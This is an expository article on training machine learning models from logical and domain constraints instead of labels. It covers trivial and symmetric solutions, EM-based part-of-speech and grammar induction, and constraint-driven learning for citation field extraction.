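# Learning from logical and domain constraints in place of labels

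## What it means to train on constraints instead of labels

Learning from constraints is a way of training a machine learning model on unlabeled data. In ordinary supervised learning, people label every training example with the correct output, such as "spam" for an email, "verb" for a word or 1.4 metres for the height of a ball. A developer who trains on constraints instead writes down a condition that the model's outputs should satisfy, such as a law of physics, a rule of logic or a known proportion of each class. Training then adjusts the model until its outputs on the unlabeled data satisfy that condition.

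Constraints are attractive mainly because a developer states a constraint once, whereas annotators have to label examples one by one. Stewart and Ermon (2017), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, concede that designing a constraint is itself a form of supervision and can take a lot of time, but the effort does not grow with the size of the dataset, and the same constraint often works on new data without changes. However, a constraint on the outputs carries less information than the outputs themselves, so many models may satisfy it, most of them wrong. Researchers have faced this problem from the word-class induction of the 1990s to the language models of 2026 that train on their own consistency, and they have usually had to add something to the constraints to get the model they wanted.

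### The two objectives

Supervised learning starts from $n$ inputs $x_i$ with gold labels $y_i$, and from a set $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the model can represent, for example every setting of a neural network's weights. A loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction lies from its label, and training searches for the function with the smallest total loss:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \big[\, \ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n) \,\big]$$

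Stewart and Ermon replace the loss with a penalty $g$ in which no label appears:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \big[\, g(x_1, f(x_1)) + g(x_2, f(x_2)) + \dots + g(x_n, f(x_n)) + R(f) \,\big]$$

The penalty takes an input and the model's own output, and it is small when the output satisfies the constraint. The regularizer $R$ expresses a preference among functions. In supervised learning it usually favors simple functions, to keep the model from memorizing its training data. In constraint learning it can also exclude degenerate solutions. Ren, Stewart and colleagues (2018) mention this use in *Adversarial Constraint Learning for Structured Prediction*, when they restate the objective for models that output a probability distribution.

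The formulas look alike, but a low loss on many labeled examples is direct evidence that the model is right about them, while a penalty of zero shows only that the outputs satisfy the condition. Stewart and Ermon write that if they are "fortunate", the functions that minimize the penalty but not the loss will be "either nonexistent or too strange to converge to in practice". The choice of network, the regularizer and the training procedure therefore all help to rule out wrong functions that labels would otherwise rule out.

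### Two emails, one of them spam

A toy example makes the problem exact. A developer wants a spam filter and has no labeled emails, only a large collection of pairs, and knows that exactly one email in each pair is spam. The filter reads one email at a time and outputs $f(x)$, its probability that email $x$ is spam. On each pair the two outputs should add up to 1, so a suitable penalty is

$$g = (f(x) + f(x') - 1)^2$$

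The perfect filter outputs 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, and its penalty is zero on every pair. The rule is therefore a *necessary* constraint, meaning that the right model satisfies it. Constraints are *sufficient* if they exclude every wrong model that training can reach. The pair rule is not sufficient, because a filter that always gives the opposite answer also has a penalty of zero, as does one that outputs ½ for every email.

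With unlimited data, in which any spam email can turn up beside any legitimate one, it is possible to list all the solutions. Take two spam emails and pair each with the same legitimate email. Both must receive 1 minus the output for that legitimate email, so both receive the same number. All spam therefore gets some output $c$, all legitimate mail gets $1 - c$, and the penalty is zero for any $c$ between 0 and 1. The right filter has $c = 1$ and its opposite has $c = 0$. (With limited data things are worse. A flexible network can memorize an arbitrary choice for each pair, and $n$ pairs of distinct emails allow $2^n$ such choices.)

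The filter with $c = ½$ is a *trivial solution*, a model that satisfies the constraint while ignoring its input. Trivial solutions are a problem in practice because they are easy to learn. A network that Stewart and Ermon trained to track a walking man always converged to a constant output until they added terms to prevent it, called *sufficiency terms*. For the spam filter, a small reward for outputs far from ½ is enough to leave only $c = 1$ and $c = 0$.

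If-then rules can fail in a related way. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a digit classifier whose training data contain no labels for the digit 6. The classifier is instead given the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6. It can satisfy this rule by never outputting 9 for a rotated image, but then the "if" part never applies and the classifier learns nothing about what a 6 looks like.

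The sufficiency term does not distinguish $c = 1$ from $c = 0$, because exchanging "spam" and "legitimate" everywhere changes neither the penalty nor the reward. Such an exchange is a *symmetry* of the constraints. The right filter is not *identifiable* from pairs, meaning that even unlimited pairs would not single it out. A single gold label, such as one email known to be spam, is enough to do so.

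*Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary* (2020) proves the same result in a slightly different setting, where the pairs are independent draws and each is marked by whether its two members belong to the same class. If a classifier misjudges a share $R$ of the pairs, then either the classifier or its exact opposite misjudges a share $(1 - \sqrt{1 - 2R})/2$ of the single examples. For one of the two spam filters, an error of 18% on pairs therefore corresponds to an error of 10% on emails. If one class is larger and the developer knows which, the pairs are also enough to identify the right filter. They are not enough in the spam example, because its classes are equal in size by construction.

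Larger problems tend to have more symmetries. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give the case of four network outputs, A to D, each of which should stand for a different digit from 0 to 3. The rules are that A and D add up to 3 and that B and C add up to 3. Eight assignments satisfy both. Fixing B as 1 forces C to be 2 and leaves A and D free to swap, so two assignments remain and a second label has to decide between them. (The paper gives four remaining assignments, which is the count if two outputs may share a digit.)

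A wrong solution of this kind can go unnoticed for a long time. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. The training data record only whether stopping was correct. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights makes the right decision every time, even if the training data cover every combination of the two. The error surfaces when someone reuses the network in an ambulance, under a rule that permits crossing red lights in an emergency.

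### What a constraint can restrict

Constraints differ in how much of the output they tie down. An email filter can illustrate the main kinds.

| What the constraint restricts | Example |
|---|---|
| One output | An email from someone in the user's contacts is not spam |
| Several related outputs | Exactly one email of a pair is spam |
| An average over many predictions | About 90% of emails with the word "lottery" are spam |
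| The total for a group | 12 of the 50 emails in this folder are spam |
| A set of candidate labels | This email is advertising or fraud, not personal mail |

An *expectation constraint* restricts an average without fixing any single prediction. *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a program that labels parts of speech and must find at least one verb per sentence, averaged over its possible analyses, weighted by their probability. An analysis with no verb can therefore keep some probability. Many methods also use *soft constraints*, which a model may violate for a penalty, because most rules about real data have exceptions.

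The group in a group total is called a *bag*, and how much a bag reveals about its labels depends on its proportions. If all 50 emails in a folder are spam, every label is known, but if only 25 are, the proportion doesn't help label any single email on its own. Candidate sets vary just as widely in how much they reveal, with complementary labels at the weak end. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) defines these as labels of classes to which an example does *not* belong. In a ten-class problem, one complementary label leaves nine candidates.

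*A General Framework for Learning from Weak Supervision* (2024) instead divides the field into candidate labels, aggregates, pairs and unlabeled data. *FastBUS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses four similar categories, including noisy labels. Both classify by the kind of annotation that comes with the data, which hides a difference in how much work people have to do. Somebody has to count the spam in each folder, whereas the rule about the user's contacts only has to be written once to apply to any number of emails.

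### Probabilistic models in brief

Much of the work before neural networks took over, and some of it since, uses probabilistic models, and a few terms recur.

The *likelihood* of a model is the probability it assigns to the observed data. Maximum likelihood training chooses the parameters that maximize this probability.

A *latent variable* is a quantity in the model that does not appear in the training data, such as the part of speech of each word in a plain text. To compute the likelihood of a text $x$, the model sums the joint probability of $x$ and $y$ over all possible values $y$ of the latent variables: $p(x) = \sum_y p(x, y)$. The *posterior* $p(y \mid x)$ is the model's distribution over the latent variables given the input, for example 70% noun and 30% verb for the word "watch" in a certain sentence.

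A *hidden Markov model* treats a sequence as generated by a chain of hidden states. In part-of-speech tagging, the states are the tags. Each tag $y_i$ depends only on the previous tag, and each word $x_i$ depends only on its own tag, so the probability of a tagged sentence is $\prod_i p(y_i \mid y_{i-1})\, p(x_i \mid y_i)$.

*EM*, short for expectation maximization, trains models with latent variables by alternating two steps. The E-step computes the posteriors under the current parameters. The M-step refits the parameters as if those posteriors were observed counts, so the "watch" above counts as 0.7 of a noun and 0.3 of a verb. No round lowers the likelihood, but EM can stop at a local maximum, where the likelihood is higher than at any nearby point but lower than at some point further away. The starting point therefore matters.

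Hidden Markov models have the same problem as the spam example. Swapping two hidden states throughout the model leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the text alone cannot show which state is "noun". A deeper problem, according to Ganchev and colleagues, is that maximizing likelihood may lead the latent variables to capture common but irrelevant correlations in the data instead of the categories the researcher had in mind.

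A *log-linear model* scores every possible output with a weighted sum of features, such as "the word ends in -ing and the tag is verb". It converts the scores to probabilities with $p(y \mid x) = \exp(w \cdot \phi(x, y)) / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the exponentiated scores over all outputs. In this form the model assigns no probability to the inputs themselves, so unlabeled text gives it no likelihood to maximize, and a constraint has to provide the training signal.

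*KL divergence* measures how far one distribution $q$ is from another, $p$: $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$. It is zero only when the two are equal. The order matters. If $q$ is an even split and $p$ is a 90–10 split, the divergence is about 0.51 (with natural logarithms), while swapping them gives about 0.37. Constraint methods often use KL divergence as the penalty, for instance between a known class proportion and the proportion among the model's predictions.

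### Where gold labels still enter

A method can keep gold labels out of its loss and still depend on them, for example through initialization. The solution EM reaches can depend on where it starts, so a developer can steer it with a few labeled examples or a dictionary of permitted tags. A neural network may also start with weights from earlier supervised training.

Gold labels also enter through tuning, which is a larger and better documented route. Every method has settings, such as the weights of the sufficiency terms and when to stop training, and these are usually chosen by comparing accuracy on a validation set with gold labels. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) examines methods that learn from pseudo-labels, which rules or other imperfect sources produce. All of the methods generalized better than their pseudo-labels when gold labels were used for validation, but they barely did when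 pseudo-labels were used, and the models chosen with pseudo-labels were no better than models with random settings. A simple model trained directly on the gold validation labels did as well as the best of the methods.

Training this way can still involve a substantial amount of labeled data. According to *Losses over Labels* (2022), WRENCH, a standard benchmark for weak supervision, reserves 10% of its data for validation, which is often enough to train a supervised model. The paper's own method, however, remained competitive with little validation data, and on one dataset it beat a supervised model trained on the same labels.

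*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that most algorithms for learning from candidate sets also tune on gold labels, probably most often with early stopping, although the problem as originally defined allows none. For many of the algorithms, adding those labels to the training data helped more than tuning on them. The paper proposes criteria that need no gold labels, such as the share of held-out examples for which the prediction falls inside the candidate set. Such a measure can't detect errors that satisfy the constraint. On the spam pairs, for example, it would give the right filter and its opposite the same perfect score.

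Someone also has to identify which class each group represents. If a model has sorted emails into two groups, it can't be used as a spam filter until at least one label, or an equivalent fact, shows which group is spam. Researchers often do this during evaluation by trying every match between groups and classes and reporting the highest accuracy. With two classes, the reported accuracy can then never fall below 50%, and a filter that is wrong about every email scores 100%.

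Evaluation requires gold labels, and Stewart and Ermon say they used labels only for this. Measuring accuracy does not change the model, but if a researcher sees a poor score, adds a sufficiency term and trains again, the labels have influenced the loss.

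## Inducing word classes and grammars by likelihood alone

In the 1990s and 2000s, computational linguists tried to learn parts of speech and grammars using little more than the minimal requirement that a latent variable help predict the data. They gave each word a hidden tag, or each sentence a hidden parse tree, and ran EM to maximize the probability of a collection of text. Merialdo (1994), in *Tagging English Text with a Probabilistic Model*, states the assumption behind this approach, that the correct model is the one whose tags best predict the words, but his own experiments contradicted it.

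### Taggers that lose accuracy in training

Merialdo used 42,186 sentences of Associated Press news, about a million words, in which annotators had marked the part of speech of every word. He set aside 2,000 sentences for testing. His tagger was a hidden Markov model in which each tag depends on the two tags before it. He first estimated its probabilities from counts in some number of tagged sentences, then ran ten rounds of EM on all 40,186 training sentences, using only the words. The table gives the percentage of test words it tagged correctly.

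| Tagged sentences behind the starting model | Before EM | Best round of EM | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.0 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| 2,000 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.4 |
| 5,000 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 94.9 |
| 10,000 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 95.0 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 95.2 |
| 40,186 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 95.2 |

EM improved poor starting models but made good ones worse. When the starting model was estimated from all the tagged sentences, ten rounds of EM raised the number of test-set errors from 1,365 to 2,183, even though the training text became more probable under the model. Ten rounds on a million words without any tagged sentences gave 86.6% accuracy, less than the 90.0% from simple counting in 100 tagged sentences.

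Even the top row of the table depends on gold labels. Merialdo gave the tagger a dictionary of permitted tags for each word, which he compiled from the hand-tagged corpus, including the test sentences. Almost half of the words in the text had only one permitted tag, which is a large part of why choosing randomly among the permitted tags already scored 77.0%.

He also tried constraining EM. One version kept the tag proportions for each of the 1,000 most frequent words at their values in the tagged text. This reduced the errors after ten rounds from 2,183 to 1,784, still well above the 1,365 before EM. Another version, which used a simpler model, kept the overall proportion of each tag fixed, which made almost no difference (2,141 errors instead of 2,196). A good tagger should come close to satisfying both constraints, but many worse models also satisfy them, so EM could still end up with one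 of those.

Merialdo advised measuring accuracy on tagged held-out text after every round and stopping when it falls, which amounts to tuning on gold labels. *Does Baum-Welch Re-estimation Help Taggers?* broadly supports his advice (Baum-Welch is EM for hidden Markov models). The paper distinguishes three patterns of training, and in two of them accuracy ends up lower than it began.

### Grammars from random starting points

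Carroll and Charniak (1992), in *Two Experiments on Learning Probabilistic Dependency Grammars from Corpora*, tried to learn sentence structure in the form of a dependency grammar, which links each word to another word, its head. In "the dog barked", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" on "barked". They wrote a small grammar by hand, generated about 10,000 words of artificial sentences from it, and checked whether EM could recover it. The sentences consisted of parts of speech instead of words, so the program only had to find the links.

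Carroll and Charniak describe the results as "uniformly awful". In the true grammar a pronoun has no dependents, but the learned grammar had lost that rule, and its most probable rule for pronouns made a verb depend on the pronoun. On training sentences of up to eight words, the learned grammar needed 1.245 bits per word to encode the text and the true grammar needed 1.220. The true grammar therefore gave the text a higher probability, so the failure came from EM stopping at a local maximum rather than from the likelihood criterion. They then restarted EM from 300 random sets of rule probabilities and got 300 different grammars, none of them correct.

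In a second experiment they restricted which parts of speech could depend on which. For instance, a noun could not depend on an adjective, nor a verb on a pronoun. Six such prohibitions were enough for EM to find the true grammar, which it had failed to do with likelihood alone, and it never needed sentences longer than 15 words. But the researchers used the true grammar to choose the prohibitions. They began by permitting only the dependencies it contained and then relaxed the restrictions as far as they could.

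Klein and Manning (2004), in *Corpus-Based Induction of Syntactic Structure*, blame the random starting points more than the model. When they started a similar model from uniform probabilities, it found 44.7% of the links, ignoring their direction, in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English news text. A random tree scores 41.7%, and linking every word to its neighbor scores 53.2%. Another earlier model, trained on over 30 million words, scored 39.7%, below the random tree. It linked words that often occur together, such as "congress" and "bill", whether or not one plausibly depended on the other.

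### The dependency model with valence

Klein and Manning proposed a model that can learn how many dependents a head takes, a property known as valence. Earlier models could learn that nouns before a verb attach to it, but not that a verb has only one subject. Given two nouns followed by a verb, they attached both nouns to the verb.

The new model builds a sentence from the top down, and in most of the experiments it works on parts of speech. Each head generates its dependents on one side, moving outward, and then those on the other side. Before each possible dependent there is a decision whether to stop. Its probability depends on the head $h$, the direction $d$, and whether the head already has a dependent on that side, recorded as $v$. If generation continues, the probability of choosing dependent $a$ depends only on the head and the direction. The part of the tree below $h$, written $D(h)$,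 therefore has the probability

$$P(D(h)) = \prod_{d} \Big[ P_{\text{stop}}(\text{yes} \mid h, d, v) \prod_{a} P_{\text{stop}}(\text{no} \mid h, d, v)\, P_{\text{choose}}(a \mid h, d)\, P(D(a)) \Big]$$

where $d$ is left or right, $a$ runs over the dependents on that side, and $v$ takes its value at the time of each decision.

EM started from a guess about the trees in which each word took the same number of dependents and nearby words were more likely to be linked than distant ones. Klein and Manning write that this was partly to "point the model in the vague general direction" of plausible linguistic structures. The guess thus contained some knowledge of language that was not in the likelihood.

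On sentences of up to ten words, the percentages of links with the correct head and direction were as follows.

| Language | Random tree | Adjacent words | Dependency model with valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.1 | 33.6 | 43.2 |
| German | 21.8 | 32.6 | 36.3 |
| Chinese | 35.9 | 30.2 | 42.5 |

As far as Klein and Manning knew, theirs was the first published result to beat the adjacent-word baseline for English. The lead was much smaller on English sentences of all lengths, where the model found 54.4% of the links, ignoring direction, and the baseline found 53.2%. The model also took gold part-of-speech tags as input, so people had already done part of the analysis.

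Some of the errors were differences in convention. In a phrase such as "the dog", the model made "the" the head, while the test trees made the noun the head. Many linguists also treat "the" as the head. When Klein and Manning changed the test trees to match, the English score rose from 43.2% to 55.7%. A model cannot learn the annotators' convention from the text alone, so even a perfect account of the grammar could lose points.

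### Matching hidden states to tags

Without a dictionary of permitted tags, a researcher has to match the hidden states to gold tags before scoring, as with the two groups of emails. *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?* (Johnson, 2007) compares two ways to do this. Many-to-one scoring gives each state the tag it coincides with most often, so several states may share a tag. One-to-one scoring allows at most one state per tag.

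Suppose a text has six nouns and four verbs, and a model puts three of the nouns in state 1, the other three in state 2 and the verbs in state 3. Its many-to-one accuracy is 100%, but its one-to-one accuracy is only 70%, because only one of the two noun states can count as "noun".

Johnson trained a hidden Markov model with 50 states on the news text of the Penn Treebank, ten times from different random starts, for 1,000 rounds of EM each. Average accuracy was 62% many-to-one but only 40% one-to-one. EM had spread the words fairly evenly over the states, whereas six parts of speech account for over 55% of the words in the gold tags. A frequent class, such as singular nouns, therefore probably occupies several states.

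To test this explanation, Johnson added a prior that favored classes of unequal size. One-to-one accuracy rose to 47%, but many-to-one accuracy fell to 50%. Reducing the number of states to 25 had a similar effect (46% and 56%), even though it left the rarer tags without states of their own. Which method is better therefore depends on the scoring. Johnson also cites later work with tag dictionaries in which preserving the true tag frequencies improved accuracy, unlike in Merialdo's experiment. However, those frequencies have to come from tagged text.

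In these ten runs, accuracy often fell in the first few rounds of training but rose again after about 100 rounds, and the runs ended with one-to-one accuracy between 38% and 45%. Likelihood and accuracy can therefore improve together for a long time when the starting point is random.

Many-to-one scores are easy to inflate, since a model with a separate state for every word occurrence in the text would score 100%. Matching states to tags on one part of the text and scoring on another would prevent this.

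### Four sources of error

A wrong grammar may come from the search, as in the 300 restarts, or from the likelihood itself, as in Merialdo's tagger. Liang and Klein (2008), in *Analyzing the Errors of Unsupervised Learning*, separate four sources of error. Let $p^*(x, y)$ be the true relation between sentences $x$ and their structures $y$. With unlimited text and computing power, a learner could find the models that maximize the expected log-likelihood,

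$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*} \log p_\theta(x)$$

Only $x$ appears in this objective, but the researcher wants the right $y$. Even the best of these models may get the structures wrong, and its distance from $p^*$ is the *approximation error*. If several models tie for the maximum, the learner may end up with a worse one, which adds *identifiability error*. A real corpus is only a sample, so its most likely model differs from the one for unlimited text, and this difference is the *estimation error*. EM may also stop at a local maximum and miss the most likely model for the sample, which is *optimization error*.

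To isolate the approximation error, Liang and Klein started EM close to the right answer, from probabilities counted in gold-labeled data, so a poor starting point could not explain a loss of accuracy. As EM ran, the likelihood rose and the accuracy fell for a hidden Markov model, the dependency model with valence, and a probabilistic context-free grammar, which builds phrases with rewrite rules.

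They then tracked which predictions changed. EM made the structures more regular than the annotators had. Annotators sometimes tag the first part of a compound noun as a noun and sometimes as an adjective, and EM moved many of these words to the adjective tag. One state, which at first contained only the symbol "#", gained words such as "Oct." and "Chapter", which, like "#", come before numbers. Grouping these words helps predict the text, even though they are not one part of speech.

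The dependency model can give a wrong structure a higher likelihood than the desired one, for example when a corpus contains only the sequence determiner, adjective, noun, as in "the old dog". In the desired tree, the determiner and the adjective both depend on the noun. After generating the adjective, the model has to continue once and then stop once, and both decisions use the same stopping probability $q$. Together they contribute a factor of $q(1 - q)$, which is at most ¼. The model also has to draw an adjective once and a determiner once from the same distribution, which contributes at most another ¼. The sequence therefore has a probability of at most 1/16 under this tree.

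If the determiner depends on the adjective instead, and the adjective on the noun, no head has more than one dependent. Every decision, and therefore the whole sequence, can then have probability 1, so maximum likelihood selects this wrong tree. On real text, Liang and Klein found that the variance in the number of dependents per noun fell from 1.38 to 0.41 during EM.

Carroll and Charniak give an example of the identifiability problem. Their toy corpus has five sentences: "noun verb", "verb noun", "verb", "determiner noun verb" and "verb determiner noun". In the intended grammar a determiner depends on a noun, but EM found a grammar in which the determiner depends directly on the verb. Both grammars give each sentence a probability of 1/5, so their likelihoods are equal, and more copies of the same five sentences would not help to choose between them.

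Likewise, a model with one state too many can split any of its states without changing the likelihood, though the researcher may care which one it splits. Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2012), in *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees*, report that probabilistic context-free grammars are not identifiable from sentences, but they developed a method that can estimate restricted versions.

More text reliably reduces only estimation error. Approximation and identifiability error, by definition, remain even with unlimited text. More text may also reduce optimization error. When Liang and Klein trained models on data generated from the same model family, EM sometimes recovered the true parameters without a carefully chosen starting point, given enough examples. But real sentences do not come from a hidden Markov model, so the parameters that maximize their likelihood can still produce the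 wrong tags.

### Changing the objective or naming a few words

One response is to add constraints, such as a limit on the number of tags per word or universal rules of grammar. Smith and Eisner (2005), in *Contrastive Estimation*, changed the objective instead. EM raises the probability of the observed sentences at the expense of every other possible sentence. Contrastive estimation raises it only at the expense of a chosen set of similar sentences, the neighborhood $N(x)$:

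$$\max_\theta \; \prod_i p_\theta\big(x_i \mid x \in N(x_i)\big)$$

If the neighborhood contains every version of a sentence with two adjacent words swapped, "the dog barked" competes with "dog the barked" and "the barked dog". All three contain the same words, so the model can't succeed by learning which words are common. It has to use the tags to distinguish the better order. The objective therefore encodes the linguistic knowledge that most such swaps damage a sentence.

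Smith and Eisner tested this on up to 96,000 words of news text with a complete tag dictionary. At the largest size, accuracy on words with more than one permitted tag was 60.9% with EM and 74.7% with the swap neighborhood. Training EM on over 1.1 million words raised its accuracy to 66.6%, so changing the objective helped more than a tenfold increase in text did.

Accuracy depended strongly on the choice of neighborhood. Contrasting each sentence with versions that lacked one word gave 59.9%, slightly worse than EM, because deleting a word often leaves an acceptable sentence. Contrasting it with all word sequences of the same length gave the best score, 78.9%, but this neighborhood relied more heavily on the dictionary. In a test on 24,000 words with a coarser set of tags, Smith and Eisner removed the dictionary entries for words that occurred fewer than three times, so those words could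 take any tag. Accuracy on all words then fell from 87.8% to 62.8% for the same-length neighborhood, from 90.4% to 71.7% for swaps and from 78.0% to 66.5% for EM.

Features such as word endings and capital letters brought the swap method back up to 78.4% with the reduced dictionary. That score came from using unlabeled text to choose the smoothing strength, a setting that keeps the weights moderate. Choosing it with gold labels would have raised the score by about eleven points, to 89.5%.

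Haghighi and Klein (2006) replaced the dictionary with prototypes, a few example words for each part of speech. A researcher might list "said" as a past-tense verb and "president" as a singular noun. Prototypes are gold labels for words in general rather than for each occurrence, and they also name the hidden states. Johnson reports that without prototypes, their model reached 41.3% one-to-one accuracy, about the same as his own much simpler hidden Markov model when trained by EM for long enough.

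## Extracting citation fields with hand-written rules: constraint-driven learning

Prototypes describe single words, but people also know facts about whole outputs, for example that a citation has only one title. Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007), in *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning*, used such facts to train a program that splits citations into fields. They had a few labeled citations, many unlabeled ones and eleven hand-written rules. The program labels the unlabeled citations, using the rules to correct its choices, and then trains on the result.

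### The task and the rules

The program assigns every word and punctuation mark to one of 13 fields, such as author, title or date. One citation is for a 1994 PhD thesis by Lars Ole Andersen, "Program analysis and specialization for the C programming language". A hidden Markov model trained on 30 labeled citations labeled "Program analysis and" as author, "specialization for the" as title, and "C" as editor. In all these errors, the field changes in the middle of a phrase. When Chang and colleagues allowed the field to change only at punctuation marks, the model labeled the whole citation correctly with the same parameters.

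Besides this punctuation rule, two others concern the citation's structure. Each field must be an unbroken stretch of words and appear at most once, and the citation must start with the author or editor. The other eight rules mostly link particular words to fields. For instance, "pp." belongs to the pages field, and a four-digit number starting with 19 or 20 is a date.

A hidden Markov model can't represent the rule that a field appears only once, because each tag depends only on the one before it. When the model tags a possible second title, it has no record of the first. Chang (2011) notes in *Structured Prediction with Indirect Supervision* that a developer could add links between distant tags, but that finding the best labeling would then take a great deal of computation, and the model would need more labeled data to learn a rule the developer already knows.

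### The constrained conditional model

Chang and colleagues therefore left the model alone and applied the rules when choosing its output. The combination is called a *constrained conditional model*. For an input $x$, it chooses the labeling

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \Big[ \lambda \cdot F(x, y) - \sum_k \rho_k \, d(y, C_k(x)) \Big]$$

The first term is the model's score, a weighted sum of features. For a hidden Markov model, it equals the joint log-probability of the words and tags. $C_k(x)$ is the set of labelings that satisfy rule $k$, and $d$ is the distance from $y$ to the nearest of them, measured as the number of labels that differ. Each unit of distance lowers the total score by $\rho_k$. The rule is a hard constraint if $\rho_k$ is infinite and a soft one otherwise.

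Suppose four words with no punctuation between them have the labels author, author, date, date. Two labels would have to change to satisfy the punctuation rule, so the distance is 2. Computing this distance can be slow, so the program usually moves from left to right and counts the labels that break the rule given the labels before them, which gives 1 in this example.

Counting violations matters because some correct labelings break a rule. If the penalty depended only on whether a labeling broke the rule, further violations would not increase the penalty after one unavoidable violation.

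All the rules had the same penalty, $-\log 10^{-4}$, or about 9.2, so a single violation had the same effect as dividing the labeling's probability by 10,000. The researchers tuned this value on a development set, so gold labels influenced how strictly the program applied the rules.

The usual algorithm for finding the best tag sequence in a hidden Markov model can't handle rules that link distant tags. Chang and colleagues used beam search instead, which builds labelings from left to right and keeps only a limited number of the best partial ones. Beam search is fast enough but may miss the best labeling.

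### The CODL algorithm

The training procedure is called constraint-driven learning, or CODL. It has five steps:

1. Train the model on the labeled citations, ignoring the rules. Call its parameters $\lambda_0$.
2. For each unlabeled citation, use beam search to find the $K$ labelings with the highest scores after penalties.
3. Train a new model on all of these labelings as if they were correct, with equal weight and again without the rules.
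4. Mix the new parameters with the initial ones: $\lambda = \gamma \lambda_0 + (1 - \gamma) \lambda_{\text{new}}$.
5. Return to step 2 with the mixed model, for five cycles in total.

Only step 2 uses the rules, so step 3 can use any ordinary training method. Without rules and with $K = 1$, steps 2 and 3 are *hard EM*, a version of EM that uses only the most probable labeling instead of weighting every labeling by its posterior probability.

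Chang and colleagues kept 50 labelings because there may be several equally good ways to repair a violation. If the model outputs 11101000 and the rule requires all the 1s to come before the 0s, changing one digit can give either 11111000 or 11100000. Training on only one of them could bias the model. In practice, keeping 50 labelings instead of one made little difference. With five labeled citations, accuracy was 71.0% for $K = 50$ and 70.6% for $K = 1$.

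Step 4 keeps the model from drifting too far from the labeled data. The 2007 paper reports $\gamma = 0.1$, a weight of one tenth on the initial model. Chang's thesis, which repeats the experiments with some changes, gives 0.1 in one place and 0.9 in others, where it says this setting puts more weight on the labeled data. So it is unclear how much weight the labeled citations had in the experiments.

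### Rules in training and rules at test time

The experiments used 5 to 300 labeled citations, 1,000 unlabeled ones and 100 for testing. Chang and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with different labeled citations and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of words and punctuation marks labeled correctly. "Weighted EM" is hard EM with the mixing step, and the last three columns add the rules to it.

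| Labeled citations | Supervised, no rules | Weighted EM, no rules | Rules in training only | Rules at test time only | Rules in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.1 | 63.6 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| 20 | 70.1 | 75.0 | 79.4 | 84.0 | 86.1 |
| 300 | 86.1 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 93.4 | 93.5 |

With five labeled citations, using the rules in training added 7.4 points to weighted EM, using them at test time added 8.9, and doing both added 14.2. With 300 labeled citations, the gains were 1.1, 6.3 and 6.4 points. So if the rules are already used at test time, using them in training as well adds 5.3 points with five labeled citations but only 0.1 with 300.

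Hard EM without the mixing step lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 80.7% when it started from 300 labeled citations. Merialdo's tagger had deteriorated in the same way. Adding the mixing step turned this loss into a small gain, even without the rules.

A hidden Markov model can't learn a rule that it has no way to represent, which would explain why the rules remained so useful at test time. Chang used his best system, which was 94.5% accurate, to label the 1,000 unlabeled citations, and trained an ordinary hidden Markov model on these and the 300 labeled ones. Without the rules, this model reached only 88.2%. The rules helped even a model whose training data included the test citations, raising its accuracy on them from 95.6% to 99.2%.

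Chang and colleagues emphasize that 20 labeled citations with rules gave about the same accuracy as 300 without them. This comparison somewhat favors CODL, because a developer with the rules and 300 labeled citations can use the rules at test time. Simple supervised training with the rules applied this way reaches 92.5% accuracy, compared with 86.1% for CODL with 20 labeled citations.

Some rules helped much more than others. The thesis uses a slightly longer list of twelve rules. In its experiments with five labeled citations, the punctuation rule alone raised accuracy from 64.6% to 71.2%, about half the gain from all twelve. The rule that a citation starts with the author or editor made no difference.

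### Hard and soft rules

The second task was to find 12 fields, such as rent and size, in apartment advertisements from Craigslist. Many of the word rules came from Haghighi and Klein's prototypes. In advertisements, as in citations, a field usually changes only at a punctuation mark or a new line. With 100 labeled advertisements and no unlabeled ones, accuracy was 76.3% without rules, 78.7% with hard rules and 80.6% with soft rules. The soft penalty was $-\log 0.1$ per violation, equivalent to dividing a labeling's probability by ten each time.

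Because of such exceptions, the right model would sometimes violate the rules. Enforcing them as hard constraints forces an error in every exceptional case. If the rules are soft, the model can violate one when it is confident enough in its prediction.

Chang's thesis derives the penalties from a probabilistic argument instead of tuning them. Let $P_k$ be the probability that a label breaks rule $k$, and let $c_{k,i}$ be 1 if label $i$ breaks it and 0 otherwise. The thesis multiplies the model's probability by a factor for each rule and each label:

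$$\Omega(x, y) = p(x, y) \prod_k \prod_i P_k^{\,c_{k,i}} (1 - P_k)^{1 - c_{k,i}}$$

Taking logarithms gives the constrained conditional model again, apart from a constant that does not affect the choice of labeling. The penalty for each violation of rule $k$ is $\rho_k = \log \frac{1 - P_k}{P_k}$. For example, if 1% of the labels in the training data break a rule, its penalty is $\log 99$, or about 4.6.

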